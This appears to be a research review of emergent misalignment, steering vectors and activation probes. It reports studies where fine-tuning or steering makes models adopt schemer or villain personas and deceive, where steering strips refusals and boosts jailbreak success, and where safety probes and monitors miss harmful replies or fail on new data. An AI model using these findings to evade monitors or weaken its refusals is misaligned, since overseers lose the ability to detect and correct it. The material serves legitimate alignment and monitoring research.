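Outsiders can't repeat this analysis on GPT-4o because OpenAI hasn't released its weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues applied the method to four open models. They fine-tuned two versions of each model on the same subject, one with harmful answers and one with good answers, and compared the two versions with each other instead of with the original model. This excludes changes that come from the subject alone.

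The team then read descriptions of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most had no obvious connection to alignment. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the harmful versions, while latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active. They chose about 30 candidates per model and steered the good versions with each.

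| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers when steered | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
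| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

Steering with single latents causes misalignment in all four models, which supports the general finding, but only Gemma 3's strongest latent closely resembles latent 10. The others suggest that a model can also become misaligned through the persona of a bigot, a propagandist or a schemer. As in GPT-4o, the size of a latent's increase did not predict its effect.

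As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents picked at random from the same pool of latents with large changes. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the latents chosen by their descriptions. The descriptions therefore help identify latents that produce misaligned answers, although four in five of the chosen latents did not.

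Steering could also repair the harmful fine-tuned models. Increasing a Llama latent for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in the model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment may involve losing the assistant's character as well as gaining a worse one, which fits the evidence from the Assistant Axis. The latents that caused the most misalignment weren't always the best at removing it, and in Gemma 2 and Qwen, steering away from the most harmful latent failed to repair the model across subjects.

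To find out where the harmful latents come from, the team searched a million web pages for the text that activates them most. They found many fictional villains, accounts of coercion and control, and cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages made models incoherent but not reliably misaligned, even when the team presented the pages as answers to suitable questions. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training Gemma 3 on these made it give misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. The subject matter therefore contributes to the misalignment, and so does either the direct question-and-answer style or some quality of machine-written text.

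### One shared direction, or many?

Other researchers have looked for the common cause of emergent misalignment without using an autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from one misaligned model by taking the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned replies. Ablating this direction also reduced misalignment in models trained on different bad data. Researchers studying persona vectors likewise found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along the direction for evil.

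*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests whether such a structure exists before the harmful training. For each of four subjects, it extracts four directions for a reckless persona from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The sets have an overlap score of 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random sets. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the persona directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just about a third of the misalignment.

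A drawback of the removal was that the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The model may have lost the ability to represent any bad character, or the intervention may have kept it from learning the harmful behaviour at all, which would have left nothing to generalise.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in the philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?*, propose that persona directions are "gateway features", each of which gives access to a wide range of behaviours the model has already learned. They argue that a few thousand lines of insecure code can't plausibly teach a model to give evil medical advice, hold extreme political opinions and invite Hitler to dinner. In their view, the model must already be able to do these things, and fine-tuning makes them accessible by moving its activations along the persona direction. A common form of fine-tuning can do this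 by adding a constant vector to the residual stream, as steering does. They also cite evidence that steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as we would expect if the direction has to be set before the model selects a behaviour.

The proposal explains well why the effect spreads so quickly from one subject to many. The evidence from layers is weaker, because almost anything that influences the content of an answer has to act before the last few layers. The latents in GPT-4o also suggest that there are several gateways, each leading to a somewhat different set of harms.

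### Explanations without an evil persona

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

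That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harm on a single prompt, because the team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer. For the three advice datasets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data showed no such link, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

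Changing only the format of the data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the code model's direction in the medical model raised them to 15.3%.

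This is strong evidence against a misalignment direction common to every dataset. It is harder to reconcile with the GPT-4o result, where latent 10 rose after both insecure code and bad advice. The results may differ because a difference of means combines the toxic persona with everything else that distinguishes two sets of replies, including their format, while a sparse autoencoder can assign these to separate latents. GPT-4o may also simply differ from Olmo.

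Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 across four fine-tuned models, but only −0.08 when the same models followed the evil prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlations under the evil prompt ranged from +0.69 in Gemma-3-27B to −0.66 in Olmo. Olmo's correlation was almost the same after fine-tuning (−0.65), so the contrast doesn't hold for every model. Prompts that resemble the training data might also activate the harmful persona more strongly, in which case both distance and persona would be involved.

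Schreiber and Goldstein question how general the effect is. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code. Only the two chat models above 200 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code than from secure code in both training runs. Vetter and colleagues found misalignment in all four of their much smaller models, but they trained on harmful medical, legal and security answers, which seem to have a stronger effect than code. They also tested their models with Betley's eight questions, while Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences.

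The models that did become misaligned did so late in training. By the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, they had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of seven cases, stopping there would have avoided misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as a product of overtraining. This fits with a persona latent that grows gradually and changes the model's answers only once it is active enough, as the mixtures with 5% bad data suggest. Measuring the latent at each checkpoint would show whether it rises before misalignment appears.

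## What steering along a direction proves

Steering GPT-4o towards its toxic persona latent made it answer like a villain, and adding an evil vector had a similar effect on several open models. These results don't establish that a model uses the added direction to represent the trait. Any large disturbance might have changed the replies in the same way. The direction might act on something related to the trait, such as the tendency to refuse. It might also work when a researcher adds it even though the model never uses it otherwise.

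*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why steering works. It also describes conditions under which all the directions that make a concept more likely are parallel, so the concept has only one direction. But researchers have extracted vectors for the same concept that aren't parallel. Three evil vectors for OLMo-3-7B had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other, and some of Gemma-2-9B-it's refusal directions were close to perpendicular. Either the conditions don't hold, or the vectors contain a lot that is unrelated to the concept.

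### Ruling out a general disturbance

The usual control is to steer with a random vector of the same length. Persona vectors passed this test in OLMo-3-7B, which shows that their effect there depends on their direction, not just their length.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. As a control, the researchers defined the plane using the refusal direction and a random second direction. This made control over refusal noticeably worse in most models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was an exception, perhaps because the refusal direction was enough by itself.

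A direction can steer a model better than random directions do without being the only one that works. A trait could have dozens of effective directions, and a random vector would still be nearly perpendicular to all of them. Vectors for unrelated traits, or vectors built from shuffled labels, are stricter controls because they come from real differences between the model's activations.

### A trait that depends on a sum

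Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers make the reply more evil in proportion to their sum. The activation starts at (1, 1).

| Vector added | New activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 4 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 3) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 |

The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles, yet they have exactly the same effect on the reply. An experimenter who tried only (2, 0) might conclude that the first number represents evil. But in ordinary conversations, evil replies might come entirely from increases in the second number. The vector (2, 0) would then reliably control the trait even though the model never uses that direction to produce it.

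The two vectors differ by (−2, 2), which lowers the first number by 2 and raises the second by 2, so the sum stays the same. For the same reason, adding any multiple of (−1, 1) to a steering vector doesn't change its effect.

### The non-identifiability result

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extend this reasoning to real models in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that a steering vector is not identifiable, meaning that observations cannot determine it even in principle, because infinitely many other vectors produce the same outputs. They argue that this is true even for a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer.

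Their proof assumes that the outputs change smoothly with the activations, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering at this layer can affect the output at all. It also treats the effect of steering as linear, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ is the list of next-token scores without steering, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each score changes with each number in the activation. If some vector n has no effect on the scores, then Jn = 0, and J(v + n) = Jv. The vector v plus any multiple of n therefore has the same effect as v. In the toy case, J is the row (1, 1) and n is (−1, 1).

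The argument depends on such a vector n existing, which the three assumptions don't guarantee. A model may have 50,000 words in its vocabulary and only a few thousand numbers in an activation, so every direction could affect some word's score. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice most directions have almost no effect. As evidence, they report that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions.

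This estimate measures the directions in which activations normally vary, which may differ from the directions that affect the output. A model's output might change a lot when its activations are pushed in a direction in which they rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two sets of directions coincide. The number of prompts also limits the estimate. If each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could show variation along at most 199 directions for any model.

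The slopes also change from prompt to prompt. Suppose the reply to some prompts depends only on the first number. Adding (0, 2) would then do nothing on those prompts, while adding (2, 0) would still work, so a researcher could tell the two vectors apart. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference has no effect on any prompt. Testing more prompts therefore helps distinguish vectors if the prompts involve different parts of the computation, but not if the same directions have no effect on any of them.

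Steering experiments can still identify part of the vector under this proof. In the toy case, every vector that raises the sum by 2 has the same projection onto (1, 1), and only the rest of the vector is arbitrary. An extracted vector may therefore contain a lot that is irrelevant to the behaviour, and successful steering doesn't show which part matters.

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of the paper, lists extra assumptions that would make a vector recoverable, such as that traits vary independently, that the true vector has few non-zero entries, or that it stays consistent across layers. These are strong assumptions. Formality and politeness, for example, often occur together, so they don't vary independently.

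### How well orthogonal changes worked

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector v as a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then generated random unit vectors perpendicular to v, and compared steering with v alone to steering with v plus one of these random vectors. Separate classifiers scored the replies to 100 new prompts for the trait.

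They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.2, d is 0.1. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 standard deviations on average, so the random vectors had no detectable effect on the trait.

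This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because v was present in both conditions. The test shows that v still works when an irrelevant vector is added to it, but not that an orthogonal vector can replace it. If a random direction has no effect on formality, a researcher would expect the same result even if v were special. The added vectors may also have been small. In a separate study of style vectors, the average length at layer 16 was about 2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 15 in Qwen2.5-7B. If the trait vectors were of similar length, adding a vector of length 1 would be a modest change in Llama and a slight one in Qwen.

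A second test used orthogonal vectors as long as v and measured the change in the next-token scores directly.

| Model and trait | Shift from adding v | Further shift from the orthogonal vector | Distance between steering with v and with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
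| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |

In Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector changed the scores about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was smaller than the distance in the last column for every trait, but geometry alone predicts that. Adding the orthogonal vector moves the activation by one vector length, while v and an unrelated vector of equal length end about 1.41 lengths apart. If direction made no difference, the ratio of the shift to the distance would be about 1/1.41, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios range from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so only Llama shows an effect beyond what geometry predicts.

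The researchers' explanation is that v changes many words' scores in a coherent way, while a random vector's changes cancel out and favour no particular meaning. This fits the results, but it describes vectors that have the same effect on one trait and different effects on everything else, whereas the formal result concerned vectors with identical outputs.

A better test replaced v with a second vector for each trait, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than d = 0.27. If both vectors change the trait, this is direct evidence that quite different directions can have the same effect. But the reported effect sizes compare the vectors with each other, not with an unsteered model, so two vectors that did almost nothing would also look equivalent.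 That possibility is hard to dismiss for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors point in largely opposite directions.

The equivalence also didn't always hold. When the team compared v with v plus an orthogonal vector on several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers. Noise makes estimates less stable, but it also increases the standard deviation, which would normally make d smaller.

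### Which traits respond, and on which tasks

A vector that works only on prompts like those used to build it may depend on their format or subject. Testing it on different prompts can reveal this, and can also show differences between vectors that looked equivalent on the original prompts.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on short questions like the ones used to extract it, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Then they had the steered models write summaries and emails.

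Even on the original questions, steering toward some styles barely produced them or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions worked well in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions worked badly. The researchers suggest that steering suits styles that are already common in a model's output and affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering adds the same vector at every token.

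Many styles weakened in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and headers transferred poorly in both models, although the tweet style became stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because GPT-4.1-mini judged the original replies from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o judged the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Scoring both sets with the same judge would show how much the styles actually weakened.

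Combining vectors weakened the traits further. With two styles at once, average trait scores on the original questions fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four styles on the writing tasks, most methods produced no sign of the requested styles. If each vector stood for a separate representation, adding two should come closer to producing both traits than it did.

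*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

| Behaviours | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
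| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible, since a constant vector can hardly contain Curie's biography, but their results don't consistently support it. When they varied the steering strength, familiar characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table.

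Trait scores rose and then fell as steering became stronger, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. This makes the result for hallucination, one of the most steerable behaviours, harder to interpret. Its score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, but as with the 53-trait audit, we would need a comparison with random vectors to know how much of that increase comes from disturbing the model in general.

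There is also no reliable way yet to predict from a vector whether steering with it will work. Bas and Novak found no correlation between steering success and how far apart the positive and negative examples were (−0.045). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that it matters more whether the differences between paired examples point in a consistent direction than how large they are. If two pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), which resembles both differences. Pairs that differ by (2, 6) and (2, −6) have the same average, but it resembles neither difference. Steering is also less reliable when the positive and negative examples overlap along the steering direction, because moving an activation in that direction then doesn't clearly take it from one set to the other.

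### Effects on refusal

A steering vector can change more than the intended trait. In the toy case, suppose evil still depends on the sum of the two numbers, but refusal depends only on the second. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) make the reply equally evil, but only (0, 2) affects refusal, so a test that measures only evil can't distinguish them.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured such effects in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with simple jailbreaks. Across models and behaviours, the effect of steering on the success of these jailbreaks ranged from a 57% increase to a 50% decrease. The changes correlated with how far each vector pointed along or against the model's refusal direction.

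In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Sabrina Tang and colleagues studied preventative steering, in which researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that would otherwise teach it that trait. The vector makes the data easier to predict, so training shifts the weights less toward the trait. The vector is removed after training. Earlier researchers had recommended the method because it preserves general knowledge, but they hadn't checked how it affects refusal.

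Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, gradually increasing the steering coefficient from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and how strongly they still tended to hallucinate.

| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
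|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector was meant to prevent hallucination, but it had a much larger effect on harmful compliance. Most of the fall in compliance came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and scores on a general knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across coefficients, so ability tests would not have revealed the fall in compliance.

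The team suggests that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. The audit also suggests that adding a vector might have limited what the model learned from the hallucination data, including the loss of refusal. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of the requests after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data itself seems to weaken refusal. Adding random vectors of the same length during training would test this explanation.

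The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another test set. In the larger Qwen model, compliance did not change overall on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, but that is unlikely for the hallucination results because they are large and similar across models.

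The audit also tested subtracting the vectors from the original models while they generated text. This kept both traits below 6% in every model, usually with little loss of coherence. But in Llama, subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength cut coherence to 40%. The original models started with much lower levels of the traits, so we can't tell from these figures which method removes a trait better.

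### Personas from prompts and from steering

If steering puts a model in the same state as an instruction to adopt a persona, the two should have similar effects on safety. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Persona Non Grata*, using 25 personas based on the Big Five personality traits. For each persona, they wrote a short system prompt and, separately, steered the models with the sum of the relevant trait vectors. They gave the models about 380 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to count unsafe replies.

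| Model | Unsafe replies, prompted | Unsafe replies, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

With prompts, the most dangerous personas were broadly the same across models, but steering produced a different ranking in Llama. The persona that was both highly conscientious and highly agreeable was among the safest with a prompt, giving unsafe replies 3.8% of the time, but the most dangerous with steering, at 81.8%. Adjusting the steering so that the persona was equally evident on harmless questions didn't remove the reversal. The unsafe replies were coherent and on topic, so the classifier wasn't just mislabeling gibberish as unsafe.

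Steering also produced different activations from prompting. At the layers that matter most for safety, activations from a system prompt and from a prompt with added examples had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, while steered activations had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20 with the prompted ones. This is evidence against inferring that a model produces a trait in a certain way just because adding a vector produces that trait. A vector can make replies sound conscientious without recreating the state that an instruction to be conscientious would create.

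Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the refusal direction. In Llama, the conscientiousness vector points against this direction more than any other trait vector does, so steering towards conscientiousness also steers away from refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, because steering away from conscientiousness should then strengthen refusal. Yet the low-conscientiousness persona gave unsafe replies 29.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the model with neither a persona nor steering. Part of the damage probably comes from disturbing the model's activations, whatever the direction. Steering with random vectors of the same length could measure this effect.

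The differences between models are harder to interpret because the team gave every trait vector a length of 1 and steered all four models with the same coefficient. The strength needed can differ greatly between models, as it did for Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Gemma, the rate of unsafe replies ranged only from 9.5% to 11.7% across personas. The team takes this as a sign of robustness, but the vectors may have been too weak to have much effect. The reversal recurred in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at a coefficient of 4, where the conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe replies 60% of the time, compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona.

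### Control without a unique representation

Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional", and they don't claim that steering is ineffective. A developer who wants fewer evil replies needs a vector that works on the relevant prompts without unacceptable side effects, but it doesn't have to be the only such vector. Activation capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks in Qwen and Llama, and that result would stand even if many other directions had the same effect as the Assistant Axis.

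Having several directions that control the same trait can be useful. If (2, 0) and (0, 2) control a trait equally well but only (0, 2) affects refusal, a developer should choose (2, 0). In a real model, the developer could remove the part of a persona vector that lies along the refusal direction, then check that the rest still controls the trait and leaves refusals unchanged.

The same ambiguity is more serious when researchers use the vector to measure or remove a trait. Suppose evil replies normally come from increases in the second number. Subtracting (2, 0) still makes the replies less evil, because it lowers the sum. But a monitor that projects activations onto (1, 0) measures only the first number, so its output doesn't change when a reply turns evil. Ablating (1, 0) sets the first number to zero but leaves the normal cause in place. Therefore, a vector's success at steering a trait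 doesn't guarantee that projecting onto it measures the trait well.

To show that a model ordinarily uses a direction, researchers need evidence from unsteered runs. The model's activations should project more strongly onto the direction when the model shows the trait without steering, and removing the direction in those runs should reduce the trait more than removing a comparable direction does. An unrelated direction that happens to produce the trait when added would probably fail at least one of these tests, but several related directions might still pass both.

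## How well internal readings predict behaviour in new conditions

A developer who uses a probe or a persona vector as an alarm needs it to be accurate on conversations that were not used to build it. How difficult this is depends on the alarm's purpose. Detecting a toxic prompt requires only information that is already in the text. Detecting a harmful reply while the model is writing it requires new readings as the text grows, and the alarm is most useful if it comes before the dangerous part. Forecasting later behaviour is possible only if the activations contain some sign of it in advance, as when the toxic persona latent became more active in GPT-4o before misaligned answers appeared.

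Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, the probes that Waldis and colleagues trained measured the toxicity of a prompt better than they predicted the toxicity of the model's continuation.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise far too many or far too few alarms at the threshold a developer has set.

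### Probes and text monitors

A developer can also monitor a model by having a second model read the conversation. A probe is worth adding only if it is more accurate than the second model, detects problems earlier or costs less to run. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested both approaches on the same replies from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Four probes were trained on 20,000 prompts and replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with a safety label for every reply. All four use activations from layer 48, but they differ in how they combine the tokens. The mean probe averages over all tokens, and the last-token probe uses only the final token. The rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores within each window of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

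The two text monitors were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the team fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples, and Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a ready-made safety classifier. The 346 harmful and 483 safe test replies came from two jailbreaks, one a role-play prompt called AIM and the other an instruction that suppresses refusals. The team set each threshold on 89 other replies, aiming for false alarms on 5% of the safe ones.

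| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful replies caught | False alarms on safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

The text monitors rank replies slightly better than the probes do, but the two differ more in their false alarms. Every probe produced at least twice as many false alarms as the team had aimed for, and the mean probe produced almost four times as many. Only 51 of the replies used to set the thresholds were safe, so some error was inevitable. But the text monitors' thresholds came from the same 51 replies, and their false alarm rates were close to 5%. The probes' scores for safe replies may vary more from one prompt to another.

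The team then checked the 346 harmful replies and 172 safe ones every 32 characters, as a monitor would while the model was still writing.

| Monitor | Harmful replies caught | Typical position of first alarm | Safe replies with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
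| Fine-tuned text monitor | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The fine-tuned text monitor was nearly perfect on complete replies but missed over 40% of the harmful ones here, so accuracy on finished text is a poor guide to accuracy on unfinished text. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful replies and gave the earliest alarms. The rolling probe caught nearly as many with fewer false alarms, though the counts are small (3 versus 10 out of 172 safe replies). Alarm positions are measured relative to the length of the reply, so we can't tell from them whether an alarm came before any dangerous content.

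The probes' clearest advantage is how little computation they add. The rolling probe reuses activations the model has already computed, while Qwen3Guard has to process the whole conversation itself, which takes about 760,000 times as much extra computation. This advantage disappears if a developer has to run a separate model just to obtain activations.

Guan and colleagues break down their results by type of harm for methods that try to prevent harmful replies, but not for the monitors. When they used refusal suppression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any safeguard, the model gave harmful answers to 61.2% of cybercrime prompts, 40.0% of prompts about physical harm and 13.3% of prompts calling for toxic content. Steering with a probe's direction for the matching type of harm barely changed these rates, which became 56.7%, 38.7% and 13.8%. Such differences matter for monitors too, because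 if most of the harmful replies in a test set are about hacking, a probe could miss most of the harassment and still have a high overall score.

### Forecasting a reply before it begins

Guan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor can predict a harmful answer from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They used 1,250 runs of a Qwen3-4B model. For 82 of the prompts, some runs ended in a harmful answer and others in a safe one. On these prompts, a stricter test measures how often a monitor ranks a harmful run above a safe run of the same prompt. A monitor that only detects dangerous prompts would do no better than chance on this test.

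| Information available | Best AUROC over all runs | Best AUROC within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the prompt | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Activations on the prompt and reasoning | 0.696 | 0.611 |
| Text of the prompt and reasoning | 0.672 | 0.798 |

The reasoning gives some advance indication of the answer, but a monitor that reads the reasoning predicts it better within a prompt than any of the probes. At the threshold the team set, the rolling probe flagged 25.4% of the harmful runs in advance and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the safe ones.

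The activations in this test came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as it read the smaller model's reasoning, so they show what another model can infer from the text. The smaller model's own activations might contain more information, such as signs of a tendency towards a harmful answer that isn't apparent in the written reasoning. Testing this would require probing the smaller model just before it answers.

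### Data unlike the training data

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested how well probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transfer to new data. Awareness of high stakes means that the model registers when a conversation could have serious consequences. They trained logistic regression and difference-of-means probes with several ways of combining tokens. The table gives the best AUROC for any probe, first on held-out examples of the training type and then on new material.

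| Behaviour | Training examples | New examples | Held-out AUROC | New AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Unfinished facts, after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | Identical answers in honest and deceptive scenarios (AI Liar) | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Deception | The same | Honest and deceptive answers in the same scenario (Roleplaying) | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High stakes | Single messages based on situations from GPT-4o | Real conversations of several turns | 0.996 | 0.774 |
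| Sycophancy | Replies to professors' claims about cities, companies and other topics | Replies to professors' claims about arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 |

Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to the probes' performance on unfamiliar data. The same deception probes were nearly perfect on AI Liar and mediocre on Roleplaying. In both the training data and AI Liar, the honest and deceptive answers have the same wording and only the system prompt differs. The probe uses only the answer's tokens, but attention brings information from the system prompt into them, so the probe may detect that the instructions encourage deception. In Roleplaying, the instructions are the same for both answers, so this signal can't distinguish them.

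The sycophancy result may also depend on the probes detecting repetition of the user's claim. Every sycophantic reply repeats the claim, but only 29% of the candid training replies do, because the user was right in those cases. A probe that detected only repetition would therefore still classify most examples correctly. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from honest agreement. Their main comparison also has no text-only monitor, so it doesn't show how much the activations add to what can be detected from the text.

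Earlier probes on models with 70 billion parameters reached 0.964 on Roleplaying and about 0.96 on the same real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason for the gap. But they also cite the high-stakes probe team's comparison, in which the same probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. That difference is much smaller than the gap, so the training data or other details of the method probably matter too.

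Guan and colleagues found a similar loss when they applied their monitors to replies from other models, again by having the 32B model read them. The mean probe was the best of the four on the 32B model's own replies, at 0.982, but fell to 0.844 on replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught 24.1% of the harmful replies. The rolling probe did better, at 0.962, perhaps because a short harmful passage can raise its score however long or unusual the rest of the text is. On the reasoning model's replies, the rolling probe fell to 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor.

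These tests still use datasets that researchers assembled. In deployed systems, the mix of users, languages and conversation lengths also changes over time. According to Guan and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues (2026) found that probes can fail when production data shifts in this way.

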